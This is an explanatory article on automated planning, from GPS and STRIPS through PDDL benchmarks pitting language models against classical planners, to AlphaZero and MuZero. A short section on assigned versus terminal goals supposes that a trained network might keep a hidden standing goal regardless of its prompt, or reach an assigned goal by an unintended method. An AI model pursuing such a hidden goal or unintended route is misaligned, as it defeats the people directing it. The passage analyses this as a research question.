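# Planning from a stated goal: what AI systems achieve in narrow environments and what real-world input would require

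## What is given to a planner and what it must find

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs to work out how to reach an outcome someone else has chosen. Such a program, called a planner, is given a *final goal*, an outcome stated without any account of how to reach it. It must find a *plan*, a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to that outcome. Most other software, such as a payroll program, follows steps its author decided in advance. Researchers have built planners since the 1950s, and later systems have applied the idea to board games, robot arms, mathematical proof and the operation of ordinary computers.

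The line between what a planner is given and what it must find is seldom as clear as that description suggests. Someone has to tell the program which actions exist and what they do, and decide what counts as success. Often people also supply *subgoals*, the intermediate outcomes on the way to the final one. One program that "plans from a goal" can be given nearly everything while another has to find nearly everything, so a claim that a system plans means little without knowing what people supplied and what the system found itself.

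### Two early programs

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver (GPS) in about 1957 (Newell and Simon, 1976). In a 1959 article on GPS in the magazine Computers and Automation, they defined a problem as a situation in which a solver wants some outcome and does not immediately know how to get it. A solver may be able to recognise a solution without being able to produce one. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognise a checkmate, but they still have to find the moves that force it.

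GPS used means-ends analysis to find the steps to a goal. It compared the current state with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that reduces differences of that kind. If the operation did not yet apply, making it apply became a subgoal, which the program handled the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated the method with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can change, but the car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries but must be told that the parent needs one, so the parent telephones, a step the original goal did not mention.

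In one demonstration, GPS turned the formula "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It applied three rules and set up sixteen goals and subgoals, compared with thirty-three for a trigonometric identity. For the logic task, people had supplied twelve transformation rules, six kinds of difference, a ranking of those differences by difficulty, and a table of which rules affected each difference. The three authors thought a program could infer the table. They also admitted that their examples follow the successful path and omit most of the trial and error, so the Computers and Automation article shows that the method can work but not how often.

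STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), applied the same strategy to a robot. Its input was a list of logical statements describing the initial situation, a set of actions, and a goal, also written as a logical statement. Fikes and Nilsson called the description of a situation a "world model". The usual word is now *state*, and *world model* has come to mean a program that predicts what an action will lead to. Each action had a *precondition*, which must hold before the robot can act, and *effects*, written as one list of statements to delete and one list to add. For instance, pushing box k from m to n requires that the robot and the box both be at m. The action deletes those two facts and adds that both are at n.

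The two lists solved a problem in an earlier planner by Cordell Green. Green's system needed explicit axioms for everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the fact that a box stays put when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) explained this in *STRIPS*, a note written before the program was finished. The program treated anything the lists did not mention as unchanged.

One of its test tasks was to turn on a light switch too high for the robot to reach. STRIPS produced a plan of six actions in which the robot pushes a box to the switch, climbs on it and turns on the light. People had supplied the idea of using a box, because the description they wrote of the switch-turning action required the robot to be on a box next to the switch. STRIPS found the actions that meet this precondition, but its plan was slightly inefficient, since the robot climbs onto the box and off again before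 pushing it. The search took 113 seconds of computer time, 83 of them spent on theorem proving. The program had no training data. Fikes and Nilsson reported two other tasks, both solved, but three tasks are too few to establish a success rate.

The physical robot could not climb boxes or work switches, so it never carried out that plan. Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recalled in *STRIPS, a retrospective* that even when the robot could carry out a plan, the resulting state often differed from the one the planner had predicted. Planning relied on the assumptions that only the robot's own actions change the world and that those actions take no time. A companion program, PLANEX, therefore supervised the execution of each plan, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe as a sequence of preprogrammed actions. After every step, PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan could still succeed.

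### A delivery worked by hand

Planning still uses the vocabulary of STRIPS in a compact form. A state s is a set of facts. An action a has a precondition pre(a), an add list add(a) and a delete list del(a). The action applies in s if every fact in its precondition is in s (pre(a) ⊆ s), and it then produces the new state (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a). The goal G is also a set of facts, and the *goal test* checks whether G ⊆ s. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that ends in a state containing G, where each action applies in the state left by those before it.

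Parcel delivery has long been a standard benchmark for planners, and *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) opens with a postal service and its trucks. The smallest interesting case has one truck, one package and two cities, A and B. The truck and the package start in A, and the goal is to have the package in B. The truck can drive between the cities, load a package in the same city, and unload a package it carries.

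The truck is in one of two cities, and the package is in A, in B or inside the truck, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 states. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (2014) represents package locations the same way for larger fleets. *Breadth-first search* explores the states in order of distance from the start. It first generates every state that one action can reach, then every new state that two actions can reach, and so on, stopping at the first state that passes the goal test.

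| Actions from the start | States that appear for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | truck in A, package in A |
| 1 | truck in A, package in truck; truck in B, package in A |
| 2 | truck in B, package in truck |
| 3 | truck in B, package in B: the goal test succeeds |

If the truck drives off without the package, it can only drive back. The other branch gives the plan: load, drive, unload. The search tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, so it would have found any shorter plan first. The sixth state (truck back in A, package in B) would also pass the test, because the goal does not include the truck's location, but the search stops before reaching it.

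### Why the search needs a value estimate

Now suppose the truck serves five cities and carries ten packages. The truck can be in any of 5 places and each package in any of 6 (five cities or the truck), so there are 5 × 6¹⁰ states, or 302,330,880. If every package starts in the wrong city, each needs a load and an unload, so the plan has at least twenty actions, not counting the driving. Newell and Simon give the general rule that a tree with B branches at every node and depth D grows as B to the power D. The truck can always drive to any of four other cities, and those four branches alone give 4²⁰ sequences of twenty steps, about 1.1 trillion. A program that records which states it has reached need not examine more than the 302 million.

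A modern computer can do that in five minutes at a million states a second. But with twenty packages there are 5 × 6²⁰ states, roughly 18 quadrillion, and the same machine would need about 580 years. Real freight is harder still because there is more than one truck. *Introduction to AI Planning* counts 45 million possible load actions for 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. Fikes and Nilsson rejected breadth-first search for STRIPS in 1971 for this reason.

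Breadth-first search makes no use of the goal until it reaches it. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *Searching for Solutions*, calls such methods blind. They lack a *value estimate*, a number that indicates how promising a state is for reaching the goal. Planning researchers usually write it as h(s) and have it approximate the remaining cost, so lower is better.

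A crude estimate is enough for the deliveries. It is the sum of 2 for every package waiting in a wrong city, 1 for every package in the truck and 0 for every package at its destination. In any unfinished state, some package needs loading or unloading, and the truck can do that immediately or after a single drive, so a state with a lower sum is always within two actions. A program can therefore search from its current state until it finds a lower sum, move to that state, and repeat. At most 14 actions are available at any time (four drives and ten loads or unloads), so each round generates at most 14 + 14² = 210 states. The sum starts at 20 or less, so the program needs at most twenty rounds and generates at most 4,200 of the 302 million states.

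A person had to devise that sum specifically for packages. *The FF Planning System* (2011) describes FF, a planner that derives its estimate from the action descriptions alone. It solves a relaxed version of the problem, in which actions add facts but never delete any, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate. On delivery tasks, FF nearly always found a better state within two steps and very rarely had to look three steps ahead. According to *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), most planners today use an estimate of this kind to guide their search through states. Their input is usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation descended from STRIPS.

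An estimate can also mislead. In an example from the same textbook's *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, one state has a low estimate and seems close to the goal, but no path leads from it to the goal. If solutions were scattered at random among the states, no estimate would beat guessing. Search is efficient only where the problem has a pattern that the estimate reflects.

The fast method finds a plan, but not necessarily a short one. *Symmetry-Aware Transformer Training for Automated Planning* (2025) notes that finding the shortest plans for a related delivery problem, with trucks and aeroplanes, is NP-complete (no known method solves all such problems in a time that grows only as a power of their size), while delivering one package at a time gives a longer plan quickly. A programmer who knows this can write that loop directly: drive to a package, load it, drive to its destination, unload it,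 repeat. The program then needs no search, but the programmer has supplied the method along with the goal. The truck's route alone would not show whether a planner found it or a programmer wrote it.

### Where the goal enters and where the search happens

In everything described so far, the goal is an input at run time. When the dispatcher types in new destinations, the planner starts again with the same actions and search procedure, and nobody has to retrain or rewrite anything.

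A goal can also be given as a *reward during training*. Suppose engineers build a simulator of the five cities and let a neural network make deliveries in it millions of times, adding a point whenever a package arrives. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps what the system observes to an action. Nobody states the goal after that, and the network unloads packages in the right city because training strengthened whatever behavior led to points. If the firm later wants all packages at a central depot, typing "depot" will not redirect the network unless the engineers made the destination one of its inputs from the start.

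A language model usually gets its goal as words in a prompt, such as "get these ten packages to the addresses on their labels, and keep out of the centre at rush hour". Changing the goal is as easy as with a classical planner, and the words can express wishes that nobody has formalised. But the model has to interpret them. There may also be no *checker* (a procedure that decides whether the system has reached the goal), which a planner with a formal goal has by construction.

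Developers may combine these routes by training a language model with rewards for completing tasks and then giving it a new task in words. The result depends on both the training and the wording of the task, so any claim that a system "was only given the goal" must also account for its training.

Where the search happens varies similarly. Breadth-first search and FF build an explicit tree at run time, after receiving the problem, and an observer can count its states. Other programs draw many candidate action sequences, run each through a world model and keep the best. Monte Carlo tree search, common in board-game programs, grows a tree by sampling in this way.

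When a policy learns from reward, much of the search takes place during training, in the simulator. The network tries loading, unloading and driving aimlessly, and training reinforces the actions that led to reward. The finished policy can then choose "load" without comparing it with other actions, and it may deliver as well as the planner. If a road closes, a planner with a corrected description of the drive action can search for another route, but a policy that was never trained with closed roads may be unable to find one.

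A language model can also search in its written reasoning. For example, it can write out one route, detect that the truck passes the same city twice, drop the route and write another, all before it acts. Like tree search, this generates and compares alternatives. But a planner derives each new state in its tree from the action descriptions, while nothing outside the language model ensures that a package is where the written reasoning puts it. An external checker can verify this if someone provides one.

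Ranking systems by how much they search would be a mistake. Newell and Simon pointed out that chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the 1970s examined up to a million. They concluded that knowledge can replace search, since a solver that knows enough goes straight to its goal. Where the search takes place also matters, because it affects what a system can be expected to do when the goal or the world changes after training.

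### Assigned goals and terminal goals

In philosophy, a *terminal goal* is something that an agent values for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Relief from pain is plausibly a terminal goal, but money is not one for most people, since they want it for what it buys. Some philosophers and AI theorists call terminal goals "final goals", which can be confusing because in planning the final goal is the outcome at the end of the plan.

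A goal that a user assigns need not be a terminal goal of the system that works on it. Given the goal of moving the robot to location b, STRIPS stores the formula ATR(b), searches for a proof of it, and halts when it has a plan. Given a different formula, it works in the same way. Its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it values the robot's being at b. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a problem exists when a solver "desires some outcome", but GPS represented the goal as a record of an object and the target to transform it into.

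These old programs are arguably an easy case, since they are transparent and nobody was tempted to credit them with values. Trained networks are harder. A reward shapes what a network does, and training might leave the network with a standing disposition towards some outcome whatever the prompt says, but the reward does not identify that disposition. Suppose a delivery network earned its points in a simulator where all the destinations lay in the north. It may have learned to deliver packages or merely to drive north, and the training record would be the same either way. Skill at an assigned task does not show whether a system has a terminal goal.

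Success at reaching goals is evidence of competence. Better evidence of whether a system has values of its own would come from what it does when it has no assigned task, when two instructions conflict, or when someone tries to change its task. A system without values of its own can still do harm while pursuing an assigned goal, for example by reaching it through a method nobody intended.

### Two meanings of "limited data"

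People sometimes say that planners succeed in environments with limited data, and the phrase can mean two quite different things.

An environment can be narrow in its *input*. The truck's city and the positions of the ten packages, eleven values in all, fully describe a state of the larger delivery problem. A 640 by 480 pixel colour photograph contains 921,600 numbers but would not show what is behind the truck. Board games are narrow in this sense, with a few well-defined inputs and a short list of legal actions.

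It can also mean that the system has little *experience* to learn from. A robot that has practised a task for a few hours is in a low-data setting even though its camera delivers millions of numbers every second. The delivery network trained in a simulator has a tiny input but can have as much experience as the engineers are willing to pay for, because a simulated delivery costs almost nothing and damages no crates.

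Success in one kind of setting therefore does not carry over to the other. If a network masters the five cities after a hundred million practice runs, that shows it can cope with narrow input, but not that it could learn a new district from a dozen trips. STRIPS solved its tasks with narrow input and no experience because people had written out its whole world model by hand. A system that has to learn what its actions do needs experience.

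Learning quickly from a few examples in a narrow environment does not show that a system can manage with rich input. In the truck problem, someone had already chosen what matters about the streets, vehicle and cardboard boxes and reduced it to eleven values. Newell and Simon wrote in 1976 that how a system might do this for itself, building a suitable problem space and its moves from a concrete situation, was still a question at the frontier of research.

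Experience can also be hard to count. A language model given a delivery problem for the first time has had no practice at it, but its training text may have contained thousands of descriptions of trucks, parcels and routes. Whether this is a low-data setting depends on whether one counts all experience or only experience of the task, so anyone who claims that a system "learned from almost nothing" needs to specify which they mean.

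## Planning tasks written in formal language

The person who writes a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes its small world completely, supplying the final goal, the starting state and a rule for every action. A system given the task needs no observations or experience of the domain and only has to find the steps that reach the goal. Classical planners do this by search. Large language models failed almost completely for years, but the best now solve about as many tasks as the best planners.

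### What a PDDL task contains

PDDL dates from 1998 and splits a task into two files. The *domain file* lists the types of object, the possible relations between them and the available actions. For a delivery firm, it might define driving like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
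```

Names that begin with a question mark are placeholders that a planner replaces with trucks and cities from the task. The precondition requires the truck to be in the first city and a road to connect the two cities. The effect deletes the old location and adds the new one, as the delete and add lists did in STRIPS. The *problem file* lists the actual trucks, cities and packages, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The same domain file, a hand-written world model, can therefore be used for thousands of tasks.

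### How LAMA searches

Studies of language models most often use the planner LAMA for comparison. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) describes a version that combines two value estimates, called *heuristics*. One is FF's estimate, the length of a plan for the simplified task without deletions. Suppose the truck and package 1 are in city A, package 2 is in city B, and each package has to go to the other city. The shortest real plan has six actions: load, drive, unload, load, drive back, unload. In the simplified task, a truck that has driven to B is also still in A, so it needs no return trip and five actions are enough. This estimate is one action too low, but a program can compute it quickly.

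LAMA's other heuristic estimates how much work is left by counting the *landmarks* still to be reached. A landmark is a fact that every plan must make true at some point. Package 1 cannot reach B without first being inside the truck, so "package 1 in truck" is a landmark.

LAMA begins with a greedy search. It keeps a list of the states it has generated but not yet explored, takes the one that looks most promising, generates its successors and adds them to the list. If a route leads nowhere, the search resumes from another state on the list. Once LAMA has a plan, it uses the remaining time to look for shorter ones using weighted A*, which also counts the actions already taken.

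### Language models and planners on 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave planners and language models the same PDDL files. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest in which planners work on the same tasks under fixed limits, and generated 45 new tasks in each to reduce the risk that a model had seen the solutions in training. In Blocksworld a system restacks blocks, in Sokoban it pushes boxes around a grid, and in Miconic it runs a lift. In Childsnack it makes sandwiches for children with allergies, and in Spanner it collects spanners to tighten nuts at a gate. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than a thousand steps.

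Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools. Its prompt contained the two PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. Corrêa and his co-authors also ran LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. These planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. A plan of any length counted if it passed VAL, a program that simulates a plan using the PDDL description and rejects it if any action's precondition fails or the goal does not hold at the end.

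The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. Its last two columns show the results after the experimenters replaced every name with a random string.

| Domain | LAMA | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
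| Floortile | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| All 360 | 204 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

DecStar solved 227 tasks. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. One of GPT-5's valid plans, for operating a lift, had 1,729 steps.

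Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, but the two are better described as about equal, because the lead is small and depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Childsnack and Spanner, where the same short pattern of actions repeats many times. The planners solved more tasks in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport, and in Rovers LAMA solved more than twice as many as Gemini. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain after seeing the results would give a total of 253 tasks, more than Gemini solved.

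### The same tasks with meaningless names

A language model that reads "drive" and "truck" can draw on what it has learned about driving trucks. Replacing such words with random strings removes that help, but does not affect a classical planner, which uses only the logical structure of the task. With the words replaced, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks, while the drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than 6 per cent.

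Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning, which Google exposes, and found that the model often worked out which domain it was facing from the structure alone, despite the strings. For example, it inferred that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. In the four domains it never identified, its score fell only from 141 tasks to 134, so recognising familiar domains cannot explain most of the result.

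Gemini may still benefit from remembering standard solutions. In Blocksworld, it often used the well-known procedure of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. This resembles the delivery loop a programmer can write without any search. The tasks were new, but the domains have been public for years and their standard solutions may well appear in training text, so the result does not show how the model would perform in a domain nobody has written about.

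### What remains of the claim that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models, in 2023. There and in a series of related papers, they argued that language models cannot plan. According to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026), the main finding was that the models' plans often looked plausible but failed validation, especially when the experimenters had disguised the names. The critics thought the models were matching patterns in text without working out what each action would change.

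This was a fair description of the models of the time. As late as 2025, Goebel and Zips found that the best two of nine language models solved only 63.4 per cent of 93 older competition problems. The description no longer fits all language models. PlanBench has become too easy for some of them, since its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent of the tasks in four PlanBench sets, including disguised ones, without a planner's help. But in the same tests GPT-5.4, a more recent model, did much worse alone than when it wrote PDDL for a planner to solve.

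As critics had argued, a language model can't guarantee that its plans are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and a wrong plan can look as convincing as a right one. Scorpion Maidu failed to solve 126, but a sound planner that runs out of time or memory returns no plan, which is much safer than returning a wrong one.

Tasks with no solution expose the same weakness. Miro-Lopez-Feliu's team wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, each with a hidden PDDL model, and made ten of them impossible, for instance by asking for a tower of blocks that loops back on itself. The systems recognised that the task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts at these ten. The systems tested came from the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, and the team deliberately left out models trained for long reasoning, so current systems may do better.

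Language models also do not guarantee the shortest plan. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, and they acknowledge that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. Language models also need far more computing resources. The classical planners ran on one processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens (the word fragments in which it writes) on a single task.

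### A language model with an external checker

In 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a remedy called LLM-Modulo. A language model proposes a plan and a separate program such as VAL tests it. If the plan fails, the program returns the error, for example that step 14 unloads a package the truck is not carrying, and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes or the attempts run out. Any plan that passes is valid for the given PDDL, regardless of how the model produced it, because correctness depends entirely on the checker. The loop does not guarantee that the model will find a valid plan or that the plan will be short.

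The checker has to be a sound program. According to Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, earlier experiments found that language models made plans worse when they criticised their own work, while sound external checkers made plans better. Their own results are consistent with the finding on self-criticism. Language-model agents acted step by step in a simulator where one inapplicable action ended the run. The best agent reached the goal in 40 per cent of the solvable tasks, although the same model reached 77.5 per cent when it wrote out a complete plan in advance. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic did not raise success for any of the four models. The agents could check the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. The team recommends that a validator intercept bad actions before they take effect, but it did not test whether the agents would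 then recover.

The test on 360 tasks was in effect a single round of LLM-Modulo, in which VAL rejected invalid plans and there was no second attempt. Further rounds could have raised the number of tasks Gemini solved above 245, but not lowered it.

### A language model that writes the heuristic

The other hybrid uses a classical algorithm for the search and a language model for the value estimate. After reading the domain file and a few sample tasks, the model writes a short program that scores states, as the hand-made rule did for the deliveries. A poor program may slow the search or leave it stuck, but it cannot lead to an invalid plan, because the search still takes every action from the PDDL.

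*Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* has a language model write 25 candidate programs per domain and keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026), in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, replaced this selection with a repair loop. They wanted heuristics good enough for *hill climbing*, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. That works only if every non-goal state it can reach has a neighbour with a lower estimate. Their validator searches small training tasks for states that violate this condition. When it finds one, it sends the language model the state, its estimate and its neighbours' estimates, and the model rewrites the program.

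One of their Blocksworld examples shows what a repair involves. Block 1 sits on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The first program's estimate counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave 4 at the start. It subtracted one when the arm held a block and added two if the held block's destination was covered, so lifting either block gave 4 − 1 + 2 = 5. Both possible moves raised the estimate, so hill climbing would have stopped. The repaired program detects that the two blocks obstruct each other and starts at 6, so lifting one lowers the estimate to 5.

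With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the code, these heuristics solved an average of 623 out of 900 test tasks from ten domains by hill climbing alone. The method with 25 candidates solved 573 using the same language model and a full greedy search, and the FF heuristic solved 298. The repair loop needed an average of 3.4 candidate programs per domain. Hill climbing got stuck once in 2,700 test runs, and all other failed runs ran out of time. The 623 cannot be compared with the results on the 360 tasks, because each run had a five-minute limit and the comparison did not include LAMA or Scorpion Maidu. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reports a similar approach for tasks with numerical quantities, which in many cases matched the leading planners for such tasks.

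This may be the more useful hybrid in practice, because the language model is needed only once per domain. The resulting program can then guide any number of searches with an ordinary amount of computation.

### Who writes the world model

All these results depend on a person having written a complete and correct domain file. VAL checks a plan only against that file. If the file omits the rule that a truck holds only ten packages, a planner may load twelve, and VAL will accept the plan even though the driver can't carry it out. Researchers have therefore begun to test how much of the PDDL a language model can write from a description in ordinary language.

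Translating only the goal into PDDL is close to solved in simple settings. For *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026), Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood collected 90 informally worded goals from employees of their company. People who had never written PDDL wrote more than half of them. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and for these the correct answer was to refuse. Given the finished domain file and a list of all objects, six models from 2025 answered 92 to 96 per cent correctly.

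To write the whole problem file, a model must also recover the starting state. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 a correct domain file and a description of the task. In the classical domains where the team could test for equivalence of meaning, 93 to 100 per cent of the final files were equivalent to the reference. For tasks with durations or numerical quantities, a planner could solve nearly all the files and an automated critic accepted them, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. The comparison is strict, so a file that differs from the reference may still be correct. But a solvable file can also describe the wrong task. For example, a planner will give no sign of an error if the file places a package in the wrong city.

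The hardest version requires writing the domain file too. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that writes both files, runs a syntax checker and a planner on them, has another language model criticise the resulting plan, and revises. The task descriptions named the actions and objects and gave the start and the goal, but left out preconditions and effects. A simulator hidden from the agent checked the final plans. Using DeepSeek v4 Flash, the agent solved 95 of 106 tasks in four domains, with one run per task. Without the feedback tools it solved 68, and NL2Plan, an earlier system with a fixed sequence of steps, solved 48. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 79 by writing plans directly, but failed on all tasks with more than 100 objects.

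Three of the four domains are common in planning research, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and their PDDL may have been in a model's training data. The team invented the fourth, in which a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. The description does not mention that the arm cannot take a ring from underneath another, so the agent had to add that rule itself. It solved 93 per cent of these tasks, but only 40 per cent without the model that critiqued its plans. Writing plans directly did as well, at 97 per cent, so the formal model did not raise the success rate for tasks of this size.

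So a language model can fill in some of what a description leaves out, at least in a small and familiar kind of world. But the "ordinary language" in these studies is far tidier than a real request. The ring descriptions list every peg and ring and say where each ring starts. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) assumes a text that already describes every action and many of the relevant relations individually. In each case, a person had looked at the situation and decided which objects and facts belonged in the problem before the language model began.

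## Board games and Atari

The rules of a board game define the problem to be solved. In chess, they list the pieces, the legal moves, the effect of each move on the board and the positions that end the game, so they serve as both a PDDL domain file and a goal test. The difficulty is the size of the search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, puts the number of possible positions at about 10⁴⁷ for chess and 10⁷¹ for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. An opponent also makes every second move, so a player cannot follow a fixed plan and needs a good reply to whatever the opponent does.

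An Atari video game gives the player a screen, a joystick and a score, but no rulebook. Since 2017, one family of programs has played both board games and Atari games. AlphaZero searches using the game's rules, MuZero searches using a model it has learned, and later programs learn an Atari game from less than two hours of play. Some programs that do no planning reach similar scores, so planning may not explain how the later programs learn from so little data.

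### AlphaZero: search with known rules

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Earlier champion programs, such as Stockfish in chess, judged positions by features that people had designed, such as the safety of the king. AlphaZero instead uses a neural network that, for any position, produces a probability for every move and a value estimate, the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Higher values are better, unlike the estimates of remaining cost in classical planners.

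Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which the rules act as a perfect world model. The search consists of many simulations, 800 per move during training, and each has four steps:

1. **Select.** Start from the current position and follow the tree of positions examined so far, always taking the move with the highest selection score, until the path reaches a move nobody has tried.
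2. **Expand.** Use the rules to work out the position after that move and add it to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** Run the network on the new position to get its value and move probabilities. If the game is over, take the actual result from the rules.
4. **Back up.** Go back along the path, add the new value to the running average of every move on it, and raise each move's visit count by one. What is good for one player counts as bad for the other.

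When the simulations end, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

The selection score decides where the search spends its effort. For each move it is

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found so far, P is the network's probability for the move, n is the number of visits to the move, and N is the total number of visits to all moves in that position. The first term favours moves that have gone well. The second favours moves that the network likes but the search has neglected. The constant c sets the balance between them. In MuZero it starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N.

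Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and a position has two moves. Move A has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.2 and 10 visits. Move B has an average of 0.3, a probability of 0.8 and 5 visits. N is then 15, and its square root is about 3.87.

- Move A: 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.2 × 3.87 / 11 ≈ 0.59
- Move B: 0.3 + 1.25 × 0.8 × 3.87 / 6 ≈ 0.95

The next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far. If it returns 0.9, B's average rises to (5 × 0.3 + 0.9) / 6 = 0.4. If B's average stays at 0.3, its bonus shrinks with every visit, and after ten more simulations the search goes back to A. The search therefore uses only a few simulations on a bad move that looked good. Because it searched this selectively, AlphaZero needed to examine only about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

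The network starts with random weights and learns from games AlphaZero plays against itself. After each game, training moves the value estimate v towards the actual result z, and the move probabilities p towards π, the share of visits that the search gave each move. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, it minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Because the search looks ahead, the share of its visits that each move receives is usually a better guide to the right move than the network's first guess, which involves no lookahead. The network gradually learns to match these shares, and the improved network then makes the next search better. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2026) calls search in this role *policy improvement*. AlphaZero's search therefore both chooses moves during play and supplies the targets from which the network learns.

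AlphaZero won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It beat the shogi champion program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and won 60 of 100 Go games against its predecessor AlphaGo Zero. One of Stockfish's developers objected that the fixed minute per move and the small memory for storing positions had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish with more usual settings, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6. DeepMind later used a similar method in AlphaProof, a system for mathematical proofs.

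DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules, a way to encode positions and moves, and a limit on the length of a game, but no subgoals and no human games to imitate. Its chess network learned from 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. DeepMind could produce them in nine hours because it had 5,000 specialised processors and because a simulated chess game is exactly like a real one.

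### MuZero: search inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the game's rules to produce the next position, list the legal moves and recognise when the game has ended. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) used a neural network for all three instead. They wanted a method that could plan where nobody has written down the rules.

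MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of an Atari game, into a *hidden state*, a block of numbers with no prescribed meaning. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and produces the next hidden state and an expected reward. The third produces move probabilities and a value estimate from any hidden state. The search works almost as it does in AlphaZero, but the expand step runs the second part of the model instead of applying the game's rules. When the search backs up a value, it also adds the rewards expected along the way, counting later rewards slightly less.

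To train the model, the program takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the model the actions the player took. The model runs forward five steps, and training reduces the errors in its predictions of the reward, the value and the move probabilities. The model does not have to predict what the screen will look like, so it can leave out a background pattern that never affects the score. Earlier Atari models that tried to predict the whole image had done worse than programs with no model.

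MuZero plays without knowing the rules only in a limited sense. It does not use the rules to simulate play, but the environment gives it the legal moves in the current position and the result of each finished game, and it has to learn the rest.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it separately on each of 57 Atari games. The table compares it with the best agents of the time that used no model or search. Scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and a human tester at 100.

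| Agent | Tree search | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | no | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | yes | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
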